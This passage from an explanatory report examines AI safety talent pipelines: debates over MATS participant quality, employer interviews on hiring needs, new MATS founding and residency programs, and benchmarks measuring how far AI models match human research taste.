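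The two sides compared AI safety to different periods of physics. One of the lead authors likened it to physics just after a great breakthrough, when, in a line credited to Paul Dirac, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work." A commenter on Tsvi's side thought the field was closer to Aristotle's physics, with its Einstein yet to come. Favoring Iterators makes much more sense if the first comparison is right.

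### Did MATS participants get worse?

The dispute resumed in November 2025, when Kidd posted *AI safety undervalues founders*. In the discussion he said that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished, because he thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several rounds. He said that by the end of a program half the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence, and that they might be better at machine learning but were worse contributors to the field.

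Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. He said that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had all consistently improved, though he had no charts ready. A smaller share of participants seemed to be strong Connectors, but he thought their number had generally grown with the size of the program. Citing his own experience, he rejected the claim about half the participants, and he suggested that Habryka was seeing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors.

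The falling acceptance rate means that MATS became much harder to get into, but not necessarily that the people who got in were better, because a rate also falls when more weak candidates apply. Habryka said his own theory predicted a falling rate, since more people shape themselves to fit a program's tests as it gains prestige. Kidd replied that he hadn't offered the rate as proof by itself.

The technical measures are better evidence, but only of technical ability. Job placements depend on how many jobs there are, and Kidd had agreed not to rely too heavily on the CodeSignal test. Mentor ratings could have risen because MATS recruited more mentors who mainly want machine learning skill, as Habryka suspected. He asked whether MATS had the ratings broken down by mentor, which would show whether the same people were judging later participants more favorably. None of the measures tests whether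 someone understands the strategic problem, so participants could have improved on all of them while becoming worse in the way Habryka meant.

Kidd's claim about Connectors and Habryka's impression are compatible. If a program triples in size while the share of Connectors halves, it has 50% more Connectors, but a visitor will meet them half as often. However, Kidd gave neither the share nor the number, and someone at MATS has to judge who counts as a Connector.

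A participant in both MATS 4.0 and 8.0 met excellent people in the later round but guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer people who impressed them a lot. They said the earlier round also had more people who were very incompetent. Some participants in 8.0 seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter, who admitted to reasoning mostly without direct evidence, suggested that early rounds might have been worse on average but produced more outstanding people. If a few people account for most of the impact, as Kidd believes, the number of outstanding people would matter more than the average quality.

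Any change could also have innocent explanations. People who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied to the first few rounds, so later rounds drew on a different pool. MATS mentors largely choose their own participants, and more mentors were now running experiments. One critic complained that MATS had dropped almost all the mentors working on real alignment problems. Kidd said this referred to two people, and that MATS had consulted experts and considered past participants' feedback before making a tough decision. The critic then said the original comment had been too harsh on MATS, but still held Kidd responsible for setting better research priorities than the field as a whole.

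Kidd said he would bet that the average participant spent far more time on experiments, and less on strategy documents, than three years earlier, but he thought this was good. MATS had repeatedly offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people engaged with them compared with the seminars, which may be a drawback of leaving everything optional. The participant who attended MATS 4.0 and 8.0 recalled having to take an introductory safety course before 4.0 but not before 8.0, and proposed testing applicants on basic alignment questions without access to the internet or an AI model. Another person objected that people can build good research tools without believing in existential risk. A third replied that an early-career program has little control over what people do afterwards, so selecting applicants for motivation is the best way to influence it.

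### Paralegals and lawyers

Haimes raised a similar worry with Kidd on the podcast, saying that a friend had compared training so many Iterators to training paralegals instead of lawyers. Paralegals help existing lawyers work faster, but a young field also needs people who can start new lines of research.

Kidd thought the comparison underrated Iterators. People applying to work with Neel Nanda, for example, propose original research directions in interpretability during a ten-hour trial task. Kidd said lab leaders and the people he regards as model Connectors tell him they have too many ideas and need people to carry them out. If they're right, he added, MATS is training the right people. He asked those who dismiss all existing ideas and want radically new ones, "how will you know it when you see it?"

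The question is fair, but the testimony has the same weakness as the 2024 interviews. People with their own research agendas naturally want help with them. A program for newcomers will also produce some Iterators who don't yet meet Kidd's demanding standard.

Haimes had met one or two MATS alumni who had very good technical skills but were weaker than he wanted at rigorously forming a hypothesis, testing it and analyzing the results. Kidd acknowledged that MATS sometimes chooses the wrong people, and pointed to the research plan that participants write halfway through the program. They have to name the danger their work addresses and explain how the work would help. MATS uses the plan to decide who continues into the extension and whom to recommend to employers. Writing the plan requires participants to justify a project but doesn't test how well they analyze results.

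## How hiring needs and training changed, 2025 to 2026

### The follow-up interviews of late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update to the 2024 report. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Teichman calls the update a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also covers policy and governance, but he did fewer interviews in those areas.

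His main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before the quality drops, and more funding doesn't fix that. Organizations therefore became extremely selective and looked for people who could set a research agenda and work independently from the start. Some of the larger ones had room for more staff but couldn't get the headcount approved.

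The shortage doesn't seem to extend to short fellowships. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in the coming summer program and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. He said at least a hundred of those rejected were good enough. Both accounts can be true, because meeting a fellow once a week for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. This suggests that the shortage is of permanent supervision inside organizations, which a fellowship can't supply.

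Because a bad hire wastes supervisors' time, employers relied mostly on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from a researcher they trusted, rather than on credentials, interviews or publications. Teichman concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring because they let someone observe a candidate for months. MATS runs such fellowships, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion follows from what employers said about references.

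Frontier AI companies have two kinds of safety job, which the 2024 ranking for these companies didn't separate. Researchers test new ideas, while implementation staff build those ideas into products without making the model worse at things like coding or following instructions. Companies fill the implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, so a fellow from outside has a realistic chance at only some of the safety jobs.

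Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. In 2024 hardly anyone had wanted to hire another Connector, but most of the technical organizations now expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

Teichman doesn't give the number of technical organizations, so "most" could mean seven interviews or fifteen. His definition of Connectors is also stricter than the 2024 one, because his Connectors create entirely new research paradigms. If the interviewees had his definition in mind, they were forecasting demand for a much rarer kind of person.

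### What employers asked training programs to do

Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce little research. A four-week trial may show whether someone fits a team, but it is even less likely than three months of observation to show whether they can work independently.

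The proposal requiring the fewest resources was for mentors to give each fellow a standard evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. Academic references had become useless to employers because professors routinely call their students brilliant. The new evaluations would be more useful than those references only if mentors were willing to write unflattering ones.

The other recommendations were practice in large shared codebases, placements in real policy processes for governance fellows, and a broad grounding in forecasting, threat models and the reasoning behind different agendas. Critics had complained that recent MATS cohorts lacked this broad grounding.

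A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report held up, and worried that jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. Teichman replied that they "didn't expressly assess" this. He had the impression that the three types were still solid but the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but admitted that automation would largely replace those skills in a few years. They wanted a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". He thought the predictions were directionally correct and suggested checking again in two years.

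That impression comes from someone who had just talked to 23 employers, so it deserves some weight. A proper check would compare the 2024 rankings with the people those employers later hired. MATS is well placed to do this because it knows whom it interviewed.

### Evidence from outside MATS

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organizations working on advanced AI. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field as the hardest people to find. A chief of staff mainly builds the organization, which is close to what an Amplifier does. This gives the Amplifier claim some independent support, but Barnes published no counts, and the list doesn't use the MATS report's three types.

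Barnes is also more encouraging than Teichman. Several of Barnes's respondents said that a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from an introductory course or fellowship. But they excluded technical research jobs, where Teichman found the greatest need for experience.

The broadest account is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a late April review of about three years of published posts and documents, plus five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. It describes research managers as particularly hard to find among senior research positions, and senior operations people as also scarce. It repeats the finding that there are plenty of young researchers but few experienced ones.

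Much of this repeats the same evidence, so it is weaker confirmation than it sounds. Zurek warns that most of the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, and its account of the senior shortage draws largely on Teichman. Zurek had also been in AI safety for only four months, and asked more experienced people for feedback to compensate.

Two small rounds of interviews in 2026 covered generalists, meaning people in operations, organization-building and research management. The first drew on eight conversations and written replies, mostly from field-building and governance organizations. Personal connections were the most reliable way into these jobs. One small research organization said it had no shortage, because a referral had just filled its vacancy. The second round added 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. Most of the professionals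 had come forward after reading about the first round, so people frustrated with hiring are probably overrepresented.

### Many applicants and few hires

Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. That is four or five times the number of technical safety researchers that MATS counted in early 2024. Zurek reports that generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. One organization in the second round of interviews received 670 applications for a single job.

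Such numbers are compatible with a shortage if the job needs an unusual combination of skills. Suppose a tenth of those 670 applicants have senior management experience, a tenth know AI safety well, and the two are unrelated. About seven people would have both, and if a third of them do well on a work test, the employer has two candidates. In practice the overlap is probably smaller, because people who spent 15 years managing in industry did not spend those years working in AI safety.

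Employers may also fail to recognize good applicants. The screeners interviewed spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, and AI had made written applications less informative. People who had spent their careers in AI safety found it hard to judge experience in government or consulting. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to advance, which doesn't fit the claim that almost nobody is suitable.

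Some employers also preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Caution is understandable when supervision is scarce, but waiting for the perfect manager can make that shortage worse.

Training helps if too few people have the right combination of skills. But where employers overlook people who already have those skills, another fellowship would mostly increase the number of applications, and better references or paid trials would help more.

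### What became of the Amplifier claim

In late 2025, Kidd told Haimes that Amplifiers offered easy gains in field-building, but his account of who wants them repeats the 2024 rankings without new data. Teichman's interviews provide new data, but he counts people who turn technical work into government policy as Amplifiers, so part of the growth he reports comes from his broader definition.

Kidd's description is narrower. Like the technical program managers he compares them to, his Amplifiers need to understand code but don't write much of it. They can read research papers but don't work on the internals of language models, and their success depends on how much other people benefit. Yet he also said that plenty of great Amplifiers have no technical degree and rely on people skills, some technical context or a technical co-founder. In the 2026 interviews, one participant thought a research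 manager must have research experience, while another thought a senior professional could learn the context in weeks.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that people who might have founded or run organizations become researchers or leave the field because research jobs offer more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisors. He disclosed his own interest as a founder and described the post as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like". Zurek similarly argues that running an organization brings more money and prestige in most fields, but in AI safety it often brings little beyond what a researcher already gets.

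Kidd's numbers show that the field absorbs people more slowly than they arrive. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year, while the number of people working in AI safety research was growing 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would more than triple in three years and the number of people in the field would roughly double. Habryka replied that anyone who only wants the field to grow could join a large organization such as Anthropic, which can absorb many people. Zurek suspects that the field could use more founders but found no solid evidence of a shortage.

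Kidd admitted that relatively few MATS alumni had become Amplifiers. Status is plausibly part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that MATS had picked them for their promise as researchers.

### New programs at MATS

In autumn 2026 MATS added a Founding and Field-Building track, which ran from 28 September to 4 December with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's page *founding and field building* justifies the track by saying that management and scaling increasingly hold back high-impact organizations, and that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. The page doesn't mention the 2024 report. The report's diagnosis is similar, but Kidd had argued for founders separately in the meantime, so crediting the report with the track would be a guess.

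Fellows build and launch something new, with weekly guidance from people who have founded or run organizations. Applicants don't need a traditional research background. Halcyon, which backs new organizations in AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, asked candidates for its generalist projects to have at least five years' experience in fields such as recruiting or business operations. It planned for these generalists to match thousands of people in its database with companies that might hire them. This matching addresses the problem of overlooked applicants more directly than most training does.

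The track suits founders better than it suits the Amplifiers described in the 2024 report, though, and a fellow who starts another organization will soon need a manager too. MATS came closer to training Amplifiers with a later stream on "research amplification", which includes operational work to scale an alignment research team. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the track again for winter 2027, with Habryka among its mentors, a year after he criticized the program's participants. The first fellows finished in December 2026, so it's too early to know where they will work.

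In August 2026, MATS also opened applications for a Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One track supports researchers founding new agendas or organizations, which is close to what the 2024 report recommended for Connectors. But the Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so the unproven newcomers whom Tsvi wanted to support would still struggle to get in.

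### Automation reaches the Iterator's work

Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They had noticed that AI tools helped senior engineers more than junior ones. An experienced engineer can spot badly designed code and send it back, while a beginner often accepts it and someone else has to rewrite it. They therefore expected automation to raise the standard for human workers and make research taste and judgment more valuable.

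The first half of that forecast is coming true quickly. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic's filing to go public, that Claude was writing about 90% of the company's code by October 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. Neither figure measures hiring, but fast, competent coding is no longer scarce, and it was one of the main things frontier companies wanted from Iterators in 2024.

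The second half depends on whether people keep an advantage over AI in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of it, the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results once someone else has picked the problem. They built eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts, with at least two attempting each task. The expert or model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent did all the programming so that coding skill wouldn't be mistaken for taste.

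Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much of that time a model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost per attempt. This estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend is clearer, with the efficiency of the leading models doubling about every three months since December 2025, so most of the change came after Teichman's interviews.

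This is very close to the skill that set experienced Iterators apart in the 2024 report. Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested another of the Iterators' strengths, predicting results, and found that models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction possible given random variation.

The tasks were easier to score than most safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by half or more, although four tasks were too few to make the drop statistically significant. The experts never attempted this harder version, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen. People were also still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable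 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

None of the model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. These results don't show that invention is a lasting human advantage, but a week on a well-defined task may be a poor test of inventiveness.

TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, which matters most for Connectors. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced safety researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and because the test used only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

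People were still ahead in August 2026, but the human standard is unreliable. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by adding a discussion, keeping only confident judgments and dropping close calls. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so even the judgments they agreed on may be wrong. Employers who say they want research taste may each be looking for something different.

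Together, the two benchmarks suggest that research taste, in the sense of choosing the next experiment within an established agenda, is a risky basis for a career. Choosing which problems deserve an agenda looks safer for now, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

That fits the forecast about Connectors, and AI could also create more jobs for them. If AI lets five people do the work of 20, an organization with 20 staff could pursue four agendas instead of one and would need a Connector for each. It would also need enough computing power and four agendas worth pursuing.

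The effect on Amplifiers is harder to predict. Smaller teams need fewer people managers, but more agendas mean more coordination, and Teichman's interviewees expected people skills to become more valuable. Nobody has measured this part of the job the way Jaffe and Sherburn measured the choice of experiments.

Automation could also worsen the shortage of supervisors. Junior staff are paid to run the experiments that build research taste, and theirs are the jobs employers expect to cut. An organization that replaces its junior staff with AI saves its senior staff time now, but in five years it will have fewer people to promote.
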